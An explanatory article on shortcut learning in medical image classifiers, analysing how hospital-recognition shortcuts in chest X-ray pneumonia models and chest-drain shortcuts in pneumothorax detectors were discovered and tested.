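# How shortcuts in medical imaging models were discovered

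## What is a shortcut, and what counts as discovering one?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an X-ray, scan or photograph and outputs a score for a disease. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks. Training sets their internal numbers, called weights, using thousands of images that each come with a diagnosis, called the label. Such a model can give the right answer by relying on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not evidence of the disease the model should detect.

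Collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is a simple example. Doctors often treat it by inserting a plastic tube called a chest drain between the ribs to let the trapped air out. The tube shows up on later X-rays, so a model that detects tubes will label many collapsed lungs correctly without using the lung's appearance. But it will miss untreated patients, who need the model most. As *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) points out, a strong shortcut implies that the disease is much more common among images with the feature than among images without it.

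The current use of the term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped under one name several problems that researchers had studied separately, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture). The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. The definition above instead uses the word for the feature that such a rule depends on.

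### Why training produces shortcuts

During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores with the labels, computes a single number for the error (the loss) and changes the weights slightly to lower it. The usual loss does not take into account where in the image the evidence lies. To show the consequence, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on drawings in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new drawings with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned a rule about location, which fit the training images as well as a rule about shape would have.

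Simplicity seems to be a large part of why a network favours a shortcut when real signs of disease are also available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found in experiments that networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when every feature predicted the label equally well.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for a small network. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither is informative alone. The third number, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a small fraction of examples. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially fast. Once they classify most examples by a wide margin, little error remains to drive further learning, and the weights on the first two numbers stay small.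 As d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 where it disagrees.

The proof requires the fraction of exceptions to shrink towards zero. For a constant fraction, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network keeps the shortcut but eventually learns the true signal too. Chest drains are probably closer to a constant fraction, since some patients still have the drain after the lung has re-expanded.

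Collecting more images helps only up to a point, according to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They model training as a choice of the rule p with the lowest total cost

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D(p) the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's inaccuracy costs. A shortcut has a low L and, in the usual case, a higher D than the intended rule. The intended rule therefore wins once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. But with still more data, a third kind of rule can become cheapest: one that works out from faint cues which environment an example came from, and then exploits the correlations peculiar to that environment. In medical imaging the environment could be a hospital or a scanner. Marty and colleagues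 tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, so its application to X-rays is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

### Internal tests, external tests and the usual scores

A shortcut can pass ordinary testing. Suppose a hospital collects 2,000 wrist X-rays to train a fracture detector. Of these, 1,000 come from emergency department patients, 600 of whom have a fracture, and 1,000 come from outpatient clinic patients, 100 of whom have one. The emergency department's machine prints a small E in the corner of every image. The department is a confounder, a variable associated with both the image's appearance and the diagnosis, and the letter is a potential shortcut.

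A rule that reports a fracture wherever there is an E, ignoring the bones, has a sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it flags) of 600 out of 700, or 86%. Its specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) is 900 out of 1,300, or 69%. For a model that gives graded scores, both figures depend on the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains the AUC as the probability that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The rule based on the letter alone has an AUC of 0.77, if ties count as half.

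An internal test evaluates a model on unseen images from the same sources as the training data, and an external test uses images from other sources. Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, recommend these terms over "validation", which they consider ambiguous. In the wrist example, an internal test cannot reveal that the model relies on the letter, because an E predicts a fracture as well in the test images as in the training images. In an external test at a hospital whose machines print no letter, a model that uses only the letter gives every patient the same score, and its AUC drops to 0.5. A real model would probably also use some signs of the fracture itself, so its AUC would fall less.

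### Presence, use and harm

Three claims need separate evidence: that the image contains certain information, that the model uses it, and that patients suffer as a result. It is easy to assume that one implies the next.

The standard way to show that a confounder is present in an image is an attribute prediction test, in which researchers train a model to predict the confounder from the image and see whether it succeeds. This test is easy to pass. For example, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts that Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans.

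Many researchers run the test on a finished disease model by freezing its weights and training only a new last layer to predict, say, the patient's race. A good result does not by itself show that the disease model relies on race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared the result for a disease model with results for networks that had not been trained on medical images. A new last layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group, when it used the disease model's features, and 0.77 to 0.79 when it used features from a network trained only on everyday photographs. The AUC was still 0.67 to 0.75 when the network's weights were random. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information.

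To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and measure what happens to the predictions. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for 24 patient attributes. The team subtracted from each model's features whatever a linear formula could predict from the attribute, retrained the final classifier and recorded the loss in AUC. A patient's sex was the easiest attribute to decode (AUC 0.942), yet removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode (0.774), but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even this is evidence of association, because subtracting heart failure also subtracts image features that tend to accompany it. Editing the image itself, with everything else unchanged,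 comes closer to a causal test.

Whether a shortcut does harm depends on the errors the model makes. Researchers usually look for these with a subgroup test, which measures performance separately for cases with and without the suspected feature, or for different groups of patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found gaps in error rates of up to 30% between age groups in chest X-ray models. The gaps were larger in models whose features encoded the patient's age or race more strongly. This correlation suggests that the encoding contributes to the gaps, but other findings weaken that inference. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age from their models' features, AUC fell by 0.026 and the gaps between sexes and age groups did not narrow. Glocker and colleagues found that differences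 in error rates on one task largely disappeared after they rebalanced the test patients by race, age and prevalence, which suggests that the differences came mostly from the make-up of the test set rather than from the model.

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) tried to link a model's use of age information directly to harm. They gave a disease model a second output that predicts age, and varied how strongly training strengthened or suppressed age information in the shared features. If unfairness across ages rises and falls with that information, they infer a shortcut. For fluid around the lungs, unfairness tracked age information strongly when they selected training patients so that those with the disease were 11 years older on average, and not at all when they balanced the ages. Training on the age-skewed data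 also made errors much more unequal but slightly raised the AUC (0.901 against 0.882 for the original data), so a shortcut can improve a model's overall score while harming some patients.

Their acne model gave the usual reasons to suspect a shortcut. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its errors were unequal across ages. But varying the age information it encoded produced no systematic change in fairness. The result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so a weak effect remains possible. Brown and colleagues define "shortcut" more narrowly than most, by requiring harm. Because age is a risk factor for many diseases, they count its influence as a shortcut only when it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

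### First clue, identification, proof

The discovery of a shortcut has three stages: a first clue that raises suspicion, identification of the feature, and proof that the model relied on it. Five methods recur in the published cases, and they differ in which of the three they can provide.

Data inspection means looking for associations in images, labels and records. For example, a table might show fractures in 60% of the images with an E and 10% of those without. This can reveal a possible shortcut before anyone trains a model, but it cannot show that a model uses it. People can also search a trained model's outputs for regularities. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) warns that this depends critically on the auditor's ability to recognise the difference by eye.

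An external test measures how well a finished model performs on labelled images from another site. A fall in AUC shows that something differs between the sites, but it does not identify the cause, which could be a shortcut missing at the new site, sicker patients or different labelling habits.

A saliency map is a heat map of the regions in one image that most influence a model's output, by some stated measure. It doesn't identify which feature within a region the model uses. In the eye photographs of *Mask of Truth*, for example, a glaucoma model could be relying on the correct region without using the correct feature within it.

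A second model, called a generator, makes counterfactual images by altering an image so that the classifier would give a different answer. A person then compares the two versions and proposes what changed, which is harder when the generator has altered several things.

A controlled edit tests whether a model relies on a feature that somebody has already named. The experimenter adds, removes or swaps that feature in an image, leaves the rest unchanged and records how the model's score changes. A coarser version covers whole regions of the image. *Mask of Truth* used this method and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but the glaucoma model's AUC showed no sign of one.

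Suppose the fracture detector at the invented hospital has an AUC of 0.92 in an internal test and 0.74 at a second hospital. The drop is a first clue that the detector relies on a shortcut. The team then looks at saliency maps, sees heat in the corner of many images and finds the E there, which identifies the feature. Next, they erase the letter from 200 emergency images and paste it into 200 clinic images. If the scores fall when the letter is erased and rise when it is added, this proves that the detector uses it. A subgroup test on clinic patients with fractures, whose images never had the letter, would measure the harm.

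The same hospital could have discovered the shortcut differently. A radiographer might have mentioned at the outset that only the emergency machine prints an E, and a quick count would have confirmed that the E was associated with fractures. The team might then have made the same saliency maps to show colleagues what the team already suspected. The maps would look identical, but they would illustrate a discovery that a person had already made by knowing the equipment.

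Geirhos and colleagues wrote that shortcuts come to light, more often than not, when a model generalises in an unintended way. They gave no count of cases to support this claim about first clues, and it is difficult to check because published papers rarely record the order of events. Researchers arrange their evidence to make an argument clear, so a saliency map may open the results even though a colleague's remark came months earlier, and the external test that began the inquiry may appear near the end as confirmation. Sometimes the experiments themselves show part of the order. A team that erases a letter from 200 X-rays, for example, must already suspect that the model is using the letter.

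## How was it found that chest X-ray models recognise the hospital?

In 2018 a team led from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested whether a pneumonia detector trained at one hospital works at another. As far as the team knew, nobody had published such a test for X-ray models. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The team did not fix an analysis plan in advance, but they describe the order of their experiments, so this discovery is easier to reconstruct than most.

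The team had 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, a US government research hospital; 42,396 from Mount Sinai; and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Part of this gap was real, because most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Part of it came from labelling, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Either way, the percentages were enough to show that the hospital was a confounder, even before anyone trained a model.

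### The pooled score

Zech and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet, a 2017 network from Stanford University that detects diseases in the NIH images. They trained one version on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. All AUCs below are for patients whose images were not in the model's training data.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
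| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The joint model's AUC fell from 0.931 in the internal test to 0.815 at Indiana, and summaries of the study usually cite this statistically significant drop (p = 0.001). But the joint model still scored higher at Indiana than the two models trained at a single hospital, although its score there is imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885).

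The joint model had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled patients, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The single-hospital models had scored about the same on their own patients, so training on both hospitals had hardly changed how well the model separated sick from healthy patients within either one. An AUC compares every diseased patient with every healthy one, so the higher pooled score had to come from pairs of patients from different hospitals.

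These scores, from an external test and a breakdown of the internal test by hospital, were together the first clue. The team was probably primed to notice it, since their paper cites a December 2017 blog post about chest drains in the NIH images.

### A network trained to name the hospital

After evaluating the pneumonia models, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. On images not used in training, it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai X-rays (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana X-rays (95.6%).

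This attribute prediction test, part of the identification stage, showed that a network can tell almost without error which hospital an image came from. It did not show which visible feature revealed the hospital, or whether the pneumonia model used that information.

To locate the feature, the team made saliency maps of the hospital-naming network. The network's last image-processing layer divides the X-ray into a grid of 7 × 7 regions. For each region the team calculated a score Y for each hospital, a weighted sum of the layer's values there, and converted the three scores into a probability:

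P(NIH) = e^Y(NIH) / (e^Y(NIH) + e^Y(Mount Sinai) + e^Y(Indiana))

In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions in each image indicated NIH with a probability of at least 95%. The image with the fewest such regions had 21. The corners contributed especially strongly to the prediction.

### The metal marker

A plain heat map has few distinct spots when most of the image helps identify the hospital. For individual X-rays, Zech and colleagues therefore mapped Y(NIH) − Y(Mount Sinai) − Y(Indiana) instead, and subtracted its average over the image so that only the most influential regions stood out. One such region contained a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Hospitals use different tokens, so a token can identify the hospital.

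This heat map came to represent the study, but people often misdescribe it. It comes from the network trained to identify the hospital, which had no output for pneumonia. In the caption, Zech and colleagues claim only that models *can* use such features to predict disease where the features are correlated with prevalence. Later accounts say the pneumonia model used the marker. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify hospitals, "e.g. by detecting a hospital-specific metal token". *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) credits earlier studies with finding that hospital tokens could serve as cues for detecting abnormalities. Mount Sinai's press release, *Artificial Intelligence May Fall Short When Analyzing Data Across Multiple Health Systems*, says that the networks "cheated"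 by using the prevalence of pneumonia, but does not mention the marker.

The joint pneumonia model may well have used the token, since it is easy to detect and could have helped predict pneumonia. But the map is not evidence that the model used it.

A network also didn't need the token to recognise the hospital, since most regions of the image were enough on their own. However, each region in the grid draws on an area of the X-ray wider than its own square, so a region near the token might still include it. A better check is to remove the token and train again. Dack and Dai (*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, 2025) did something close to this with four public collections of chest X-rays, one of them from NIH. They cropped every image to a box around the lungs, blacked out the top two corners, where markers usually appear, and converted all the images to the same format and size.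 Their best network still identified the collection with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 99.3%. When they blacked out everything except the lungs, the heart and nearby vessels, the score was 99.0%.

Dack and Dai then degraded the images further. Shrinking the cropped X-rays to 32 × 32 pixels left the score at 93.7%. Shuffling all the pixels, which destroys every shape and leaves only the mix of brightness values, lowered it to 62.5%, compared with about 25% for guessing. They conclude that brightness and texture distinguish the collections and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The claim about anatomy seems too strong, because a network that received only the outlines of the organs still scored 88.6%. One difference in the outlines is that the lungs fill more of the frame in the Spanish collection than in the three American ones.

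In their heat maps of the cropped images, the heat lay mostly over the lungs, which is also where it should lie if a model is detecting pneumonia. A heat map centred on the lungs therefore doesn't rule out that a model is recognising the hospital.

Other researchers have since adopted this test as a routine check on datasets. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found strong, easily learned signatures in the same four collections. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) applied the test to three collections of breast X-rays.

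### Heat maps of a disease model

After the study's preprint came out, Zech published heat maps of a different network in a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* This network was trained to predict disease using only NIH images. On one X-ray of an enlarged heart, the heart, the edges of the image, the left-right marker and a printed label reading PORTABLE all raised the score. Technicians take portable X-rays at the bedside of patients who are too ill to move, so the label is a fair predictor of heart disease. On another patient's X-ray, taken with a fixed scanner, the area around the marker lowered the score.

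The maps for pneumonia were more worrying. The network gave one X-ray a 5% probability of pneumonia, which put it in the top few percent of the dataset. Two of the most suspicious areas of the right lung counted against pneumonia, while the strongest contributions to the prediction came from the lower edges of the frame. Zech thought the network relied more on such features for pneumonia than for an enlarged heart, probably because pneumonia is harder to see.

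These maps suggested a second shortcut, the portable scanner, which a model could use even within a single hospital. Zech could not test this properly because the NIH records do not identify which X-rays were portable. A handful of examples and a sensible explanation for them gave him a first clue and a candidate feature, but he had no subgroup test or controlled edit. He also pointed out that doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for their sickest patients, so a model using this shortcut might still pass a test on X-rays from other hospitals.

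NPR's *How Can Doctors Be Sure A Self-Taught Computer Is Making The Right Diagnosis?* gives a competing account of how the discovery began. According to the story, Zech noticed the problem because the Stanford algorithm highlights the parts of the X-ray that it emphasises, which would mean that a saliency map provided the first clue. However, some of the story's details are unreliable. It describes the algorithm raising its score for tuberculosis when it detects a portable machine, but tuberculosis is not among the 14 diagnoses that CheXNet predicts. The public code for Zech's heat maps, *reproduce-chexnet* (2018), also runs his own reconstruction of the Stanford model rather than the original.

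The two accounts probably concern different findings. Saliency maps may have drawn Zech's attention to portable scanners. For the recognition of hospitals, the study describes the test scores as coming first and the maps later. The study is the better evidence because the people who did the work wrote it at the time.

### Two scanners at Mount Sinai

The team also tested whether a network could tell departments apart within one hospital system. Of the portable Mount Sinai X-rays with a recorded department, 28,841 came from inpatient wards and 2,235 from the emergency department. A network trained to distinguish the two correctly classified every test image, 5,805 from the wards and 449 from the emergency department.

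A perfect score suggests that the images differ in some obvious way. The team looked through them and found that the wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm scanners. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air appeared white instead of black, and these images carried distinctive text showing the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. Zech and colleagues admit that they noticed these features only through this manual review, by which time they had already trained pneumonia models on the Mount Sinai data.

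The attribute prediction test gave the first clue, and people then identified the X-rays with white air by looking at the images. The paper's saliency maps concern the hospital systems and played no reported part in this. It is a little surprising that nobody had noticed these X-rays earlier, but they made up only 7% of the portable images with a known department, and researchers who handle tens of thousands of files may look at very few of them.

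Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so recognising the department could help a model predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues did not test whether any pneumonia model recognised the department.

### Ranking patients by hospital alone

How much could a model gain from knowing the hospital? Consider a rule that ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one. For a yes/no score like this,

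AUC = ½ (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate).

The test set contained 8,388 Mount Sinai images, of which 34.2% (about 2,869) showed pneumonia and 5,519 did not. It also contained 22,062 NIH images, of which 1.2% (about 265) showed pneumonia and 21,797 did not. A rule that flags all the Mount Sinai images and no NIH images has a true positive rate of 2,869 out of 3,134, or 0.915, and a false positive rate of 5,519 out of 27,316, or 0.202. Its AUC is ½ (1 + 0.915 − 0.202), or about 0.86.

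Zech and colleagues report 0.861, while the calculation above gives 0.857 before rounding. The small difference arises because pneumonia was slightly more common in the Mount Sinai test images (about 36%, judging by the model's published error rates) than in the hospital's data as a whole. They added this check only after external review of their analysis, although they could have done it first because it needs no neural network or images.

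The same arithmetic accounts for the joint model's 0.931. About 73% of all the pairs that the pooled AUC compares consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. Suppose a model ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and within each hospital ranked patients exactly as well as the joint model did. Its pooled AUC would be

0.73 × 1 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.067 × 0.733 ≈ 0.93,

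where 0.185 and 0.067 are the shares of pairs within Mount Sinai and within NIH. (The remaining pairs, under 2%, would all be in the wrong order.) The joint model's actual score is what one would expect from a model that sorts by hospital first and by signs of disease second.

The match is striking but does not prove that the model worked this way, because a model can score highly on the pooled patients without being trained on the contrast between the two hospitals. The version trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.862 on the pooled patients, although it could not have learned from those images that pneumonia was rare at NIH. The published AUCs imply that it ranked about 89% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, compared with 98% for the joint model. A model could give Mount Sinai's patients higher scores because they were sicker or because so many of their X-rays were portable.

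Not every confounder predicts pneumonia this well. The network could identify the department perfectly, but knowing the department helps very little in predicting who has pneumonia. Ranking the portable Mount Sinai test images by department, with prevalences of 41.1% and 32.8%, gives an AUC of only about 0.51 by the formula.

### Changing the prevalence on purpose

Zech and colleagues tested whether a model exploits the hospital by varying how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Every dataset had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, with equal rates in men and women. Only the division of cases between the hospitals varied. In the balanced dataset, both hospitals had a prevalence of 5%. In the two severe datasets, one hospital had 9.9% and the other 0.1%. The team trained a new model on each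 dataset, then tested it on unseen patients with the same division of cases and on the Indiana patients.

The preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives the results for all five. The third column below adds the AUC of a rule that uses only the hospital, calculated with the formula above.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
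|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model trained with equal prevalence across hospitals performed about equally well on internal and Indiana patients (p = 0.88). As the difference in prevalence between hospitals grew, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. The models had the same architecture and the same number of training patients, so the rise in internal AUC came from the association between hospital and diagnosis.

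The bottom two rows make the proof convincing because they show that the gains in the top three can't be explained only by Mount Sinai's patients looking sicker. A model that scored those patients higher for that reason would benefit when more of the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai, but would do badly when more were at NIH. When the cases moved to NIH, however, the internal AUC rose again, to 0.849. The models must have learned from the training data which hospital had more pneumonia and adjusted their scores in that direction. The gain was smaller than in the reverse case, perhaps because the sicker appearance of Mount Sinai's patients now reduced it.

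The evidence of harm at Indiana is weaker. Indiana had 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence intervals for the balanced model (0.645 to 0.819) and the worst one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap considerably. The significance tests compare each model's internal score with its Indiana score, and that gap would widen even if only the internal score rose.

It is also unclear which features the models used to recognise the hospital. The team balanced the datasets by sex but not by age, and Mount Sinai's patients were on average 63 years old, against 47 at NIH. A model could have used apparent age, the scanner, image compression or the metal token, and the results would look much the same. Zech and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they could not determine which factors produced the hospital-specific bias. The experiment also used newly trained models, so applying its findings to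 the joint model with the AUC of 0.931 is an inference, though a strong one given how closely that score fits a ranking by hospital. The team did not erase the metal token from a set of X-rays and record the change in the pneumonia score, which would have settled whether the model used it.

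## How were chest drains found in models for collapsed lung?

A radiologist noticed the drains by looking at the images, almost two years before anyone published a measurement of their effect on a model. In the hospital case, the first sign of the shortcut was odd test scores.

A pneumothorax usually appears on a frontal X-ray as a black region along the edge of the lung, without the fine markings of blood vessels (*Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture*, 2025). It can become life-threatening, and treatment has to wait until somebody reads the X-ray. In *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) therefore trained networks to detect the larger cases immediately, so that those X-rays could move up the radiologists' queue.

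Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* that doctors have already found and treated the pneumothorax in a patient with a drain, so a detector that responds to drains would put the wrong patients at the front of the queue.

### The 2017 review

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide who then published as Luke Oakden-Rayner, wrote the blog post that Zech and colleagues cited. The post's URL dates it to 18 December 2017. The NIH released its chest X-rays that year under the name ChestX-ray14, with labels that software had extracted from written reports. Oakden-Rayner wanted to know whether the labels matched the images.

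Oakden-Rayner put images with the same label side by side and judged them by eye. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reprints one of these grids, for atelectasis (loss of air from part of the lung), with red boxes around images whose label was wrong and orange boxes around doubtful ones. Oakden-Rayner concluded that the labels were often inaccurate and often described medically unimportant findings. A model trained on these labels reached an AUC of about 0.7 for one group of findings, yet it put severely abnormal lungs among the clear ones. The AUC did not reveal this problem because the test labels were wrong in the same way as the training labels.

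The problem with the pneumothorax images was that most showed patients who had already been treated. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner's later write-up of the visual review, reports that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain and that the lung had often already re-expanded. In an image of a re-expanded lung, the drain may be the only visible sign of the diagnosis.

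Recognizing chest drains as a possible shortcut requires knowing that the pale line across a chest X-ray is a drain rather than, say, a feeding tube, that doctors insert it after the diagnosis, and that the lung beside it looks normal again. Radiologists already know this, so the first clue was enough to identify the problem without a saliency map or an external test. Somebody still had to test whether a model used the drains.

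### An AUC of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) reported that test in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They use "hidden stratification" to mean unrecognised subgroups within a diagnosis on which a model may do much worse than its overall score suggests. A radiologist reviewed examples of errors made by Zech's public reconstruction of CheXNet and found that pneumothorax cases without drains were unusually common among those the model had missed.

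The paper presents this error audit as the way the problem was discovered, but the audit was hardly blind. Zech released the code in 2018, after the blog post, and the radiologist was apparently Oakden-Rayner, who already knew about the drains. The audit did add a first sign that the drains affected a model.

Oakden-Rayner then labeled which pneumothorax patients in the test set had a chest drain, and the team measured the model's performance on each group. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. At a threshold where the model correctly ruled out pneumothorax in half of the patients who didn't have it, the model detected 99% of the cases with drains and 85% of those without.

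The overall score conceals the gap because, if both subgroups face the same healthy images, it is the average of the two subgroup AUCs, weighted by the share w of cases that have a drain:

0.87 = w × 0.94 + (1 − w) × 0.77

This gives a w of about 0.59, and the sensitivities imply a similar share, 0.64. But the paper puts the share at 80%, which would make the overall AUC about 0.91. The 80% may come from the earlier visual review rather than from this test set. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses NIH test images in which 63% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain. Whichever figure is right, treated patients are the majority and have the most weight in the average.

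A more serious difficulty is that bad labels could produce much the same gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give a positive predictive value of 0.90 for cases with drains and 0.60 for those without. They don't make clear whether these figures describe the labels or the model, but the 2019 write-up gives 60% as the accuracy of the labels on drain-free images. If so, 40% of the supposedly untreated cases show no pneumothorax at all. Consider a perfect detector that has no interest in drains. It would rank every real pneumothorax above every healthy image, but it could do no better than chance on the mislabelled ones. Its AUC would be

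- with drains: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95
- without drains: 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80

These are close to the published 0.94 and 0.77. The team expected poorer labels to contribute to the gap. They also suggested that untreated cases are harder to detect, because many are small enough for radiologists to miss. So the best-known numbers show that the model did poorly on the patients who most needed it, but they are weaker evidence of a shortcut than later citations imply.

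### The replications

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* repeated the test on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,314 chest X-rays from Stanford. The team tested on 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without, and changed only how many of the pneumothorax patients had drains. Models trained on 24,000 images had an average AUC of 0.85 when all of these patients had drains, 0.81 when half did and 0.77 when none did. Training on 24,000 images instead of 4,000 narrowed the gap between all and none only from 0.10 to 0.08. The gap also remained when the team tested the same models on NIH images, since doctors at other hospitals insert drains too.

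Newer models often learn from images paired with written reports, much as OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. Sourget and colleagues tested six such models without giving them any labelled training images. According to Pedersen and colleagues, all six did better on X-rays with drains. Pedersen's team kept the image network of one of the six, MedCLIP, fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output with NIH images. In August 2026 they reported an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

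That looks like a large improvement, but the studies used different healthy images for comparison.

| Study | Test images | Healthy images used for comparison | AUC with drains | AUC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH | apparently the same for both groups | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* | CheXpert | drain-free only | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* | NIH | drain-free only | 0.81 | 0.66 |
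| Pedersen and colleagues | NIH | with drains for one group, drain-free for the other | 0.840 | 0.812 |

A model that detected drains perfectly but used nothing else in the image would have an AUC of 1 with drains and 0.5 without them in the CheXpert study. In the MedCLIP study, it would score 0.5 in both groups, because either all the patients in a group have drains or none do. The gap would be zero even though the model relied entirely on drains, so the difference of 0.028 is weak evidence of how much MedCLIP relies on them. The AUC for undrained patients with pneumothorax against drained patients without it would be more informative, but Pedersen and colleagues do not report it.

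They also attached classifiers to 16 earlier points in the network to see where its confidence develops. Images with and without pneumothorax diverged only from the thirteenth point on. The team considers this consistent with a small, local shortcut such as a drain, but it is equally consistent with the model having learned to recognise the pneumothorax itself, which is also confined to one part of the image.

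Not every detector shows the gap. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) knew about the problem and checked for it. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, they report that a system performed comparably on x-rays with and without chest tubes. The system first outlines the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax.

### Drains without a collapsed lung

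Patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax provide better evidence, because the shortcut raises their scores when they should be low. Mislabelled or difficult untreated cases can't explain that. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained models on NIH and CheXpert images and found consistently higher pneumothorax scores when a drain was present. In CheXpert, where they had drain labels for patients with and without pneumothorax, this held for both groups.

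*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes AI coding agents that build models to clinicians' specifications. At first, 40% of the false positives from the agents' pneumothorax detector were images with drains, compared with the 16% expected if drains had no influence. After an adjustment aimed at drains, the share fell to 19%. Sensitivity is usually lower on drain-free images, but after the adjustment it was 68% on those images and 60% overall.

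The two results are good evidence that models use drains, or something that nearly always accompanies them. Some doubt remains because an image with a drain and no pneumothorax label may still show a small pocket of air that was left out of the report. None of these studies erased the drain from an X-ray and measured the change in the model's score. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* listed adding and removing shortcuts as future work.

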